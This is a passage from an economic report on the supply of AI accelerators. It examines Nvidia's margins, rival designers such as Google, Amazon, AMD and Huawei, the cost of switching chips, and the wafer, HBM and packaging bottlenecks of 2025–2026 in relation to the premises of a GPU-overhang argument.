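Nvidia's own forecasts also suggest a shortage. In August its customers' plans implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), but the company expected its supply to allow growth of only 70%. Customers therefore wanted about 18% more than Nvidia thought it could deliver. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company raised its forecast to about 75% in November. *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply. Buyers may exaggerate their plans during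 a shortage to get a larger allocation, so the true gap may be smaller. But the gap exists at Nvidia's present prices, and a price cut would widen it.

Even during a shortage, a discount for one lab could make the largest training run bigger if the seller is willing to take chips away from customers who pay more.

### Monopoly markup and scarcity rent

Whether competition would add chips depends on why the margin is high. If it is a monopoly markup, the seller could profitably have more chips made but sells fewer to keep the price up, so a competitor would lower the price and increase the number of chips. If it is scarcity rent, the factories that supply wafers and memory are already fully used, so a competitor could increase its output only by reducing someone else's.

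Competition between chip designers then mainly benefits their suppliers. Suppose several companies each had a chip as good as the B200 that cost $6,400 to make and sold for $35,000. Any of them could pay thousands of dollars more per chip for memory and still make a profit, so they would bid against one another for the limited supply until much of the $28,600 margin had gone to the memory makers or TSMC. The buyer would still pay about $35,000.

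Nvidia's margin appears to have come from both scarcity and the company's strong position. In the October 2024 quarter it was 74.6%, although the severe H100 shortage of 2023 had ended and rents had fallen. If the margin had come only from scarcity, it should have fallen too. In 2026 H100 rents rose by about 40%, while Nvidia's margin was at most a few percentage points higher than in 2025. Such a steady margin looks less like the result of changes in supply than of Nvidia's better software and lack of close substitutes. This evidence is not conclusive, because Nvidia may still have been short of its newest chips in late 2024.

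Nvidia seems to have been trying to get as many chips as it could in 2026. Its commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and a seller holding back output would not have ordered that much. Whatever made its margin high, cutting it that year would have added few chips because supply was already limited.

If chip manufacturing capacity outgrows demand, Nvidia's markup will matter again. Nvidia could then either cut prices to sell more chips or leave some capacity unused, which a competitor could use to undercut it. The third premise is therefore strongest when there is no shortage, which is when the argument depends on it least.

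### How memory costs affected Nvidia's margin in late 2026

An example of rent moving to suppliers came in August 2026, when Nvidia's largest customers learned that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) reported that the increase applied to some of Nvidia's prices.

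A few days later Nvidia told investors that its own margin would fall. It expected 74% in the October quarter and 71% to 72% in the January quarter, before the margin settled at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, once the price increases had taken effect. Huang said the company had decided to "rip the band-aid off", according to Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*. The October quarter's margin was 74.8%, slightly above the forecast, but in November Nvidia repeated its forecast for the January quarter. Rising costs had also led it to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

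A fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% on revenue of $130 billion is about $4.3 billion in one quarter. Most of this probably goes to memory makers, although some may reflect the cost of starting production of Vera Rubin. Kress said that the AI build-out was causing much of the memory shortage. Demand for accelerators had therefore raised the price of the memory Nvidia needs to make them.

Nvidia's profit on each sale can rise even when its percentage margin falls. Suppose a system sold for $100 in October and cost Nvidia $25.20 to make. If its price rises to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, its production cost rises 25% to $31.60, but Nvidia's gross profit on it also rises, from about $75 to $83. This example assumes that the 15% price increase applies to everything Nvidia sells, so the real changes will probably be smaller.

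Developers lose in either case. If Nvidia's products are two thirds of the cost of a data centre, a 15% increase in their price makes the whole data centre 10% more expensive, and a fixed budget buys 9% less computing power. Premise 3 requires prices to fall towards cost, but the margin has shrunk because costs rose, which does not make training cheaper.

### Whether high margins lead to more chips

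The usual reply is that high profits eventually end a shortage, because they attract competitors and give companies the money and motive to build more factories. This argument has some merit over several years, but this report uses a one-year limit for the GPU overhang.

Nvidia does not make its own chips, so it supports expansion mainly by ordering ahead. A memory maker with a firm order for several years takes less risk when it builds a factory. Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had committed by July 2026, $267 billion covered the period to January 2029. Kress said in November that its supply agreements extended to the end of the decade. Nvidia also said it was working with all three major memory makers to increase capacity, and it announced plans to expand production with companies such as Amkor, which packages chips.

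However, an order may only reserve part of what a factory would have made anyway, without adding capacity. The rise in Nvidia's commitments between April and July was mostly for memory, which was already scarce, so some of that money probably secured chips that other buyers would have received. The commitments are better evidence that Nvidia expects to get a large share of future supply than that total supply will grow by the same amount.

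In the October quarter Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders through dividends and share purchases, equal to 36% of its operating profit and three times its operating expenses. If competition or higher costs shifted some of this profit to TSMC and the memory makers, which own factories, they might use it to build more, although they could also pay it out to their shareholders.

Nvidia uses some of its profits to help AI labs buy computing capacity. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the labs and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will lease. It expected labs that relied on this kind of support to bring in about a quarter of its business in the following year. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion would pay for about 0.8 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though the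 labs may not have spent all of the money on data centres. The investment is not a discount, because the labs gave up shares in return, but it lets them compete for chips they could not otherwise have afforded. During a shortage those chips come from other buyers, so the investment can enlarge the biggest training runs without increasing the world's supply of chips.

High margins attract competitors. A company that spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's products pays about $7.5 billion more than they cost to make, and could save a lot by designing its own chips. On the August call, an analyst noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips while Nvidia was investing in both companies. Huang replied that many such chips only run inference for one service, whereas Nvidia's can do every kind of AI work in any cloud. The total supply of accelerators depends more on whether these companies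 can find factory capacity that Nvidia would not have used.

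## Whether other chip suppliers add capacity or only compete for it

The argument's fourth premise is that firms other than Nvidia can supply accelerators. Other designers' chips already made up about a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google and Anthropic depend heavily on them. But outside China, nearly all of these chips come from the same factories as Nvidia's and use memory from the same three companies. While those factories are full, a rival designer can offer a lower price, but it can get more chips only if Nvidia or another customer gets fewer.

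### How much each designer has sold

Epoch AI tracks six chip designers and estimates that they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. The table divides the total roughly among the six:

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Share | Known large users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.3 million | 67% | Most cloud companies and labs |
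| Google | 3.8 million | 19% | Google, Anthropic |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% | Microsoft |
| Amazon | 0.9 million | 5% | Anthropic, Amazon |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | Chinese companies |
| Cambricon | 0.04 million | 0.2% | ByteDance |

The numbers for Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon come from Epoch AI's chip counts. AMD's is its estimated accelerator revenue divided by roughly $10,000 per H100-equivalent, plus an allowance for the last quarter of 2025. That revenue was about $5 billion in 2024 and $4.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Google's number is the remainder, so it would change by 600,000 if Nvidia's share were three percentage points higher or lower. But the number is consistent with Google's spending. Google paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs in 2025, which would buy about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the price of its newest model, and it had already bought many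 others in earlier years.

Epoch AI thinks all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's stock. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft also uses its own chip, Maia, and has said little about how many it has.

### Google and Amazon

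Google designs the overall structure of the TPU. Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. Broadcom's gross margin is therefore around 60%, which is high but well below Nvidia's.

Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which is the best evidence that a developer can train frontier models without Nvidia. But Google has advantages that few others share. It has worked on TPUs for about a decade, and it employs both the chip designers and the model developers.

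Anthropic's use of Amazon's Trainium is better evidence about switching, because Anthropic did not design the chip. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2s, each with about two thirds of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of them. That would be 550,000 to 830,000 H100-equivalents, or about half to 70% of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented TPUs from Google, so Nvidia probably supplied less than half of its computing power. It is unclear how much of its training Anthropic does on Trainium, and how much of its Trainium use is inference.

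These counts could be far off. A month before Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI had used analysts' reports and satellite images of data centres to estimate that there were 2.5 million Trainium2s, 1.8 times the number Amazon gave. Epoch AI left out Trainium3, a newer chip that became generally available in December 2025, because it had too little information.

### AMD and Intel

AMD is the main company other than Nvidia that sells accelerators to any cloud company or lab that wants them, but it is a much smaller supplier. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's accelerators brought in about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's revenue in nearly the same quarter was $57 billion.

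AMD's sales have also been uneven. Few customers wanted its MI325X, which launched at about the same time as Nvidia's much faster B200. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of a chip AMD had made for China, which led to an $800 million charge. Sales recovered later that year with the MI350 series. To win large orders, AMD also offered OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy stakes of up to 10% in the company.

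The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that by November 2026 AMD was winning over some smaller cloud companies, such as Cirrascale, which runs 25 data centres. The evidence that AMD's chips can handle frontier training is weaker than the evidence for Google's. One of the largest known installations of AMD chips is El Capitan, a US government supercomputer for scientific work, which has about 44,500 of them.

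Intel did worse, missing its 2024 target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi accelerators. It then forecast 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s for the following year, but by mid-2025 it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably missed that target too. The Gaudi 3's specifications are about equal to those of Nvidia's H100, yet labs were paying high prices for Nvidia's chips at the time, which suggests that buyers wanted more than a fast processor.

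### What it costs to switch

Developers write most of a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which works with many kinds of chip. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, PyTorch runs a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. A model can run on any chip that has kernels for its operations, but a poor kernel can waste most of the chip's speed. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels and includes large libraries of finished ones. AMD's equivalent is ROCm.

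About four million developers outside Nvidia use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, according to the SemiAnalysis report *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025). New methods therefore usually appear on Nvidia's chips first. FlashAttention, for example, is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. Its author released it for CUDA, and AMD took several quarters to produce its own optimised version. A lab using AMD chips in the meantime had to write its own version or train more slowly.

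More users also find bugs sooner. Patel and colleagues spent five months testing AMD's chips in 2024 and sent the company dozens of bug reports, including some about its attention kernels. At the time, PyTorch's automatic tests did not run on any MI300X, AMD's leading accelerator. AMD improved quickly after Patel and colleagues published their criticism. By April 2025 the tests included the chip, but AMD still passed only 77% of one difficult set, compared with more than 90% for Nvidia.

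Besides kernels, a large training run needs software that lets thousands of chips exchange gradients. AMD and Nvidia each supply a library for this, and Patel and colleagues found that AMD's was improving but Nvidia's was improving faster. Inference needs only a few chips for each copy of a model, so the library matters less there and a developer can more easily start using a new supplier.

Large runs also depend on reliability. If each accelerator fails once in five years on average, a run on 16,000 of them will have a failure about every three hours, and the other accelerators may have to stop and repeat some of their work. Other faulty chips are harder to notice because they keep running but return wrong numbers. Developers need software that quickly finds and replaces both kinds of chip, and in early 2025 AMD's tools for this were improving much more slowly than its kernels.

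Microsoft's experience shows that these problems can outweigh a low price. By Epoch AI's figures, it paid about $10,000 for each AMD MI300X, or around $7,600 per H100-equivalent, which was little more than a quarter of the price of an H100 in 2024. Microsoft had plenty of engineers and needed more chips, yet Patel and colleagues reported that it was disappointed and did not place follow-on orders.

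Switching chips can also mean changing the model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argued that Nvidia's advantage was never really about the CUDA software itself. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models consist partly of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each word. DeepSeek chose the shape of its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the resulting models run poorly on TPUs. A lab that plans to use TPUs from the start can choose a different shape, so it is easier to switch chips when designing a new model than to move a finished one.

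The cost of switching depends little on how many chips a company buys, so large buyers can afford it more easily. If a lab spends $3.5 billion on accelerators and needs 200 engineers for a year to move to a new supplier, at $1 million per engineer, the move adds 6% to its bill. For a company that spends $35 million and needs 20 engineers, it adds 57%. This helps explain why smaller companies have mostly stayed with Nvidia, even though Google and Anthropic use other chips at very large scale. The developers of the largest training runs are best able to switch, so software is not a lasting obstacle to premise 4.

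### Cheaper computing power from the same memory

Rival chips can be much cheaper. The table compares five that were on sale in 2025, using Epoch AI's prices. The Trainium2 figure is Amazon's own cost, and the others are what a buyer pays.

| Chip | Price or cost | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Price per H100-equivalent | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $35,000 | 2.5 | $14,000 | 77 GB |
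| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $11,000 | 115 GB |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | 83 GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 | 145 GB |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 | 310 GB |

Google and Amazon get computing power for less than half of Nvidia's price, although they also have to pay their own chip designers. AMD's advantage is smaller: the MI355X is 21% cheaper per H100-equivalent than the B200. A buyer therefore gains nothing if weaker software makes the MI355X do 21% less work relative to its peak than the B200 does. In practice, a smaller shortfall would erase the saving, because a less productive chip takes up just as much space and power.

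The last column shows why cheaper chips may not mean more computing power. Suppose memory makers can supply enough HBM for a million B200s a year, and Amazon outbids Nvidia for a tenth of it. Nvidia makes 100,000 fewer B200s, a loss of 250,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon can make 200,000 more Trainium2s, but these add only about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Total computing power falls, even though Amazon pays much less for its share of that power. If Google gets the memory instead, it can make 100,000 TPUv7s, which add 230,000 H100-equivalents and almost make up for the loss.

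This calculation uses peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Extra memory can make a chip more useful, especially for inference, so Trainium2 probably uses memory better than the table implies. The result would also change if wafers or packaging ran out before memory did. But none of the four rivals provides more computing power per gigabyte of memory than the B200, so there is no sign that switching to them would relieve a memory shortage.

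### Which suppliers add chips

A new designer that buys from TSMC and the three memory makers mostly changes who gets their output. A new manufacturer adds to it. The table sorts the suppliers by this test, for a time when the existing factories are full:

| Supplier | Who makes the processors | Effect on the number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, AMD | TSMC | Little or none |
| Meta and Microsoft, for their own use | TSMC | Little or none |
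| Cerebras, Groq | TSMC and others, without HBM | Adds some chips for inference |
| Huawei | SMIC in China, and earlier TSMC | Adds chips for Chinese companies |
| Cambricon | SMIC | Adds chips for Chinese companies |

Cerebras and Groq design chips that keep data in memory on the processor, so they avoid the HBM shortage. Their chips generate responses very quickly, and a lab that used them for inference could free GPUs for training. Both have been small suppliers. Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025, and Nvidia has since taken over much of its business. Cerebras has signed a large contract with OpenAI, but little information is available about how many chips it has delivered.

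China's suppliers most clearly add capacity rather than compete for it, because SMIC's factories do not make chips for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, equivalent in computing power to 530,000 H100s. Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, equivalent to 29,000 H100s. Together they supplied just over 5% of the computing power sold that year.

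Even this overstates how much new manufacturing capacity contributed. Huawei got many processors from TSMC and imported its HBM until the US tightened its export controls, and it could still use stockpiled chips after that. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, and if all 200,000 were Huawei's better model, China's own factories added about 150,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and up to 29,000 for Cambricon, together less than 2% of world sales.

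Chinese output is growing from this low base. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg. If all of them were as fast as the Siyuan 590, they would equal 130,000 H100s, about 1% of what the world bought in 2025. Some will be a newer, faster model, and others may be slower.

Chinese labs still want Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis estimates in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China by November 2026 (Patel and colleagues, 2026). If they provide as much computing per watt as OpenAI's fleet, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice what Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 combined. A larger supply of Chinese chips could reduce this demand and leave more of Nvidia's for everyone else, but American labs cannot expect to train on Huawei's chips.

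Outside China, rival chip suppliers would add the most capacity if they moved production away from TSMC. Li (2026) reports in *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* that both Google and Nvidia were exploring Intel as a second manufacturer. If Intel's factories have room, they could increase the total supply of accelerators by making chips for either company.

New chip designers may also help expand capacity over several years by giving factories more customers. A memory maker may be more willing to build a plant if Google, Amazon and AMD all want its output, because its sales would depend less on Nvidia's success. This could increase supply in 2028 or 2029, but not within the one-year limit of the GPU overhang.

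In the meantime, a single lab can still use rival chips to do larger training runs. Anthropic assembled one of the world's largest AI chip fleets mainly by renting Amazon's and Google's chips, without waiting for Nvidia to allocate it more.

### Whether Nvidia's orders crowd out its rivals

Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $279 billion in its August 2026 accounts and $390 billion in its November accounts. The October 2025 figure comes from a summary of its filing, *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*.

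Anton Shilov argued in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* that Nvidia's buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity". Nvidia may instead be paying for factories that no one would otherwise have built.

Nvidia does not seem to have reserved far more supply than it expects to use, so the size of its commitments does not settle whether other suppliers add capacity or only compete for it. Its November forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At a margin of 72.5%, those products would cost about $204 billion to make, so the $390 billion in commitments would cover nearly two years of production at that rate. If Nvidia uses everything it has ordered, AMD or Google may get fewer chips, but the number of accelerators in the world does not fall.

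Some of the money clearly pays for new capacity. Nvidia gave details in November in *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026):

- Kinsus, which makes substrates, the boards on which chip packages sit, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027 and reach the target in the third quarter of 2028.
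- Amkor will expand advanced packaging in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion, with part of the money paid in advance.
- SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, will add new production lines with several billion dollars from Nvidia. The extra capacity should be ready by mid-2029.

Nvidia had announced other deals in October. It was working with six suppliers on substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, and the extra supply was due from 2027 through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). Testing capacity was due to double between 2026 and 2027, sooner than most of the other expansions.

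These agreements support both readings, because Nvidia is paying for new production lines and also reserving their output. Rivals lose little if the lines would not otherwise exist, and they may gain if Nvidia moves work to its own suppliers and frees some of TSMC's packaging lines. But Amkor's agreements are worth less than 1% of the $390 billion, and even with several billion more for SPIL and others, the visible spending on new packaging lines is probably only a few per cent of that total.

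Most of the rest is orders, and their effect depends on the supplier. A small packaging company may not build without them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are much larger, and they had good reason to expand anyway because memory was already scarce. Nvidia's orders therefore probably add capacity in substrates and packaging, but in memory, which accounts for much of the money, they mostly reserve supply that rivals need.

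Nvidia's rivals are getting some of TSMC's capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's most advanced capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but that TSMC had given more of its 3-nanometre capacity to Amazon's chip unit. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to fall in 2027 while AMD used more, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Part of AMD's increase will go into ordinary server processors rather than accelerators.

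Personal relationships may also affect who gets capacity. When Huang briefly left Nvidia in November, an executive at a Taiwanese supplier told Reuters that a successor might secure less capacity, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026). This is one executive's opinion, but it fits the view that much of Nvidia's advantage comes from getting a larger share of existing output.

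Nvidia takes on risk with these orders. Its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in 2025 covered both unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents. If demand fell well below Nvidia's plans, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity it could not use, and suppliers might offer that capacity to its rivals. Those rivals could then make more chips, but only because buyers wanted fewer of Nvidia's.

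## How fast factories can make more accelerators

A factory that already makes advanced chips can switch to accelerators and deliver the first ones about four months later. That is fast enough for the argument's fifth premise, but switching can add supply only while there are other chips to displace. Until 2025, chips for phones and PCs took up most of the capacity on advanced processor lines. By 2026, AI was using more than half the output of TSMC's N3 lines and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Further growth depended mostly on new factories, which take two to three years to build.

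### From wafer to finished accelerator

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. It estimates that testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. The dies then spend about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. Packaging can't begin without the HBM, which memory makers therefore have to finish at least eight weeks before shipment.

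These times apply only to a chip that the factory already makes or has the equipment to make. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuits into the same area. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's 5-nanometre family, N5, or its 3-nanometre family, N3. Many older lines had room in 2026 because demand for consumer products was weak, but they can't make accelerators. AI has even caused shortages on some of these older lines. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), power-management chips, which TSMC makes with decades-old processes, were scarce in July because data centres needed so many.

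Building a new factory takes much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that it takes two to three years, according to *TSMC Risk*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. The company needs a cleanroom, a production hall with almost no dust in the air, before it can install and adjust the machines. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona factory by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

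### Where the spare capacity was in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. It multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the wafers, memory and packaging that each chip needs, then divided the results by estimates of world output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower share for packaging, 80% to 85%, which is still far higher than the share for wafers.

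To double their output at short notice, the four designers would have needed another 12% of the advanced wafers, or about a seventh of the 88% that other companies used. They could not have doubled their supply of HBM. Even if they had taken every other buyer's share, they could have made only about 11% more accelerators with the same amount of memory in each.

Few advanced processor lines were idle, so accelerator designers would have had to outbid other customers, which they could afford to do. The processor accounts for about $900 of a B200's $35,000 price, so doubling the price of a wafer would have added less than 3% of the B200's price to Nvidia's costs. Epoch AI therefore calls processors a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025 than memory or packaging.

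Packaging was the first serious bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, and TSMC relieved it by quickly adding lines. Epoch AI estimates from analysts' reports that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. This is the best recent example of manufacturers expanding fast, though packaging needs less new factory space than the other steps.

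HBM became the bottleneck next. Some of it had been going to China, where Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. That was nearly a fifth of the world market for the whole quarter. New US export controls then stopped most of this trade, so the American designers could buy the memory instead. By the second half of 2025 they were using almost all of the world's HBM and could no longer get much more by displacing other buyers.

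### How AI filled the N3 lines

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs. By 2026 all the main accelerator families were moving to N3, and so were many of the ordinary processors and network chips in the same servers. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026.

The rise from 12% to 60% exaggerates how much changed in a year. The 12% covers accelerators from four companies as a share of N3 and N5 together, while the 60% covers N3 alone and includes the other server chips. At the end of 2025, N3 made up about 41% of TSMC's N3 and N5 wafers. If that proportion held, 60% of N3 would be about a quarter of N3 and N5 combined, not counting the Blackwell chips that TSMC still makes on N5. AI's share of advanced processor capacity therefore at least doubled, but rose less than fivefold.

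Increasing AI's share of TSMC's N3 output from 60% to 86% gives AI 43% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. Taking the remaining 14% would add only another 16% and leave nothing for phones and PCs. So after 2027, most of the growth in N3 chips for AI has to come from new production lines.

AI also uses advanced wafers for chips other than accelerators. AI agents run a lot of ordinary software, which has increased demand for server processors made on the same advanced lines. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of ordinary processors, GPUs and other accelerators. Some HBM stacks have base dies made on N3, so making more of that memory uses capacity that could otherwise make processors.

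TSMC is getting more out of its existing buildings by converting N5 machines in Taiwan to N3, moving some production steps between factories, and closing two old factories to free space for its newest processes. SemiAnalysis expected N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026. These methods are faster than building a factory, but converting N5 machines leaves less capacity for Nvidia's Blackwell, which is made on N5 and was going to outsell Rubin in 2026.

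### Taking wafers from phones

Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers, with about 437,000 planned for 2026. That is more than the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that the four designers' accelerators used in 2025, so in principle this reserve was large. SemiAnalysis calculated what TSMC could make with part of it:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPUv7s |
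|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

With a quarter of the phone wafers, Google could have 1.5 million more TPUv7s, or about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The world bought a little over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so this would add about a third to that total.

The Rubin estimate may be low. It implies about six GPUs per wafer, compared with about 19 based on production figures for the B200, which also has two large dies. SemiAnalysis may be counting the wafers used for the server processors and network chips that each Rubin needs, or assuming that fewer dies work. If a wafer produced as many Rubins as B200s, switching a quarter of the phone wafers to Rubin would add about 2 million GPUs.

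A shift of 25% was the extreme case. In March, SemiAnalysis saw signs that phone sales would fall by a little over 10% that year because expensive memory was raising phone prices. It also thought that TSMC was giving AI customers clear priority. In April, TSMC denied that it favoured some customers over others.

TSMC's revenue does not show a large shift away from phones by the autumn. Phone chips brought in about $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $9.8 billion in the third, going by the revenue shares in TSMC's April call and in 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the October call. Meanwhile, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $22 billion to $32 billion. AI seems to have grown mainly by taking most of the new output. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because phone makers were also moving to N2, TSMC's newer and more expensive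 2-nanometre family. That move leaves N3 wafers for others even if phone revenue holds steady.

The extra processors would also need memory. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them would need about 200 million gigabytes, or nearly 5% of the world's HBM demand in 2026. Memory makers had already sold all they could produce.

### Why HBM takes so much memory capacity

HBM stacks eight, twelve or more dies of DRAM, the working memory of phones and PCs, on a base die. It takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis, and nearly four times as much with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026.

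An HBM die has thousands of vertical connections running through it, and it exchanges data with the processor over far more wires than ordinary memory does. The connections and the circuits that drive them take up space that could otherwise store data.

More of the dies also go to waste. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so taller stacks fail more often, and many accelerators are now moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones. If each layer had a 98% chance of working, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78% of twelve-layer ones. Nvidia and other customers also want HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and memory makers have found it hard to make enough dies that reach this speed.

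SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of the DRAM bits demanded in 2026. At three to four times the wafer area per bit of other DRAM, it would have taken up around a quarter of DRAM wafers.

Memory makers could use wafers from phones and PCs for HBM, but they would get much less memory out of them. SemiAnalysis calculated how much ordinary DRAM a fall in sales of consumer devices would free. The last column divides this by three to four to give the HBM that the same wafers could produce:

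| Fall in consumer device sales | DRAM freed, as a share of all DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 20–26% |
| 50% | 14% | 40–53% |

A fall of about 5% in consumer sales would free enough memory for the 0.7 million extra Rubins. SemiAnalysis expected a fall of 10% to 15%, but it thought memory makers had already allowed for this in their plans, so the fall would free little memory that AI companies were not already getting. AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in Nvidia's Rubin systems has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation.

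Memory makers also had less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to earn them much higher margins, but the shortage raised DRAM prices until DRAM margins matched, and in some cases exceeded, those on existing HBM contracts. AI chip designers would probably have to pay more in their 2027 contracts to get more HBM.

Memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The exact shares are uncertain, but a large rise makes sense because each chip now has much more memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes, and the B300 has 288.

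Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to continue through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the machines that print the circuits. But memory makers can't install more machines until they have cleanrooms to put them in, and the same is true of TSMC.

### Packaging became short again

SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2026 that the packaging shortage was easing, because TSMC had enough CoWoS capacity for the N3 wafers it could make. Four months later, Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". His account is probably more accurate for the summer, since he knows what TSMC's customers are ordering and had little reason to exaggerate a shortage that was reducing their sales.

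Both could have been right at the time. Epoch AI's figures suggest that CoWoS capacity would grow only about 1.4-fold in 2026, after growing 1.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2024. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 800 square millimetres. In October, TSMC was making five-reticle packages and developing versions of nine and fourteen. A nine-reticle package needs 80% more area than a five-reticle one, so the same production lines make fewer accelerators.

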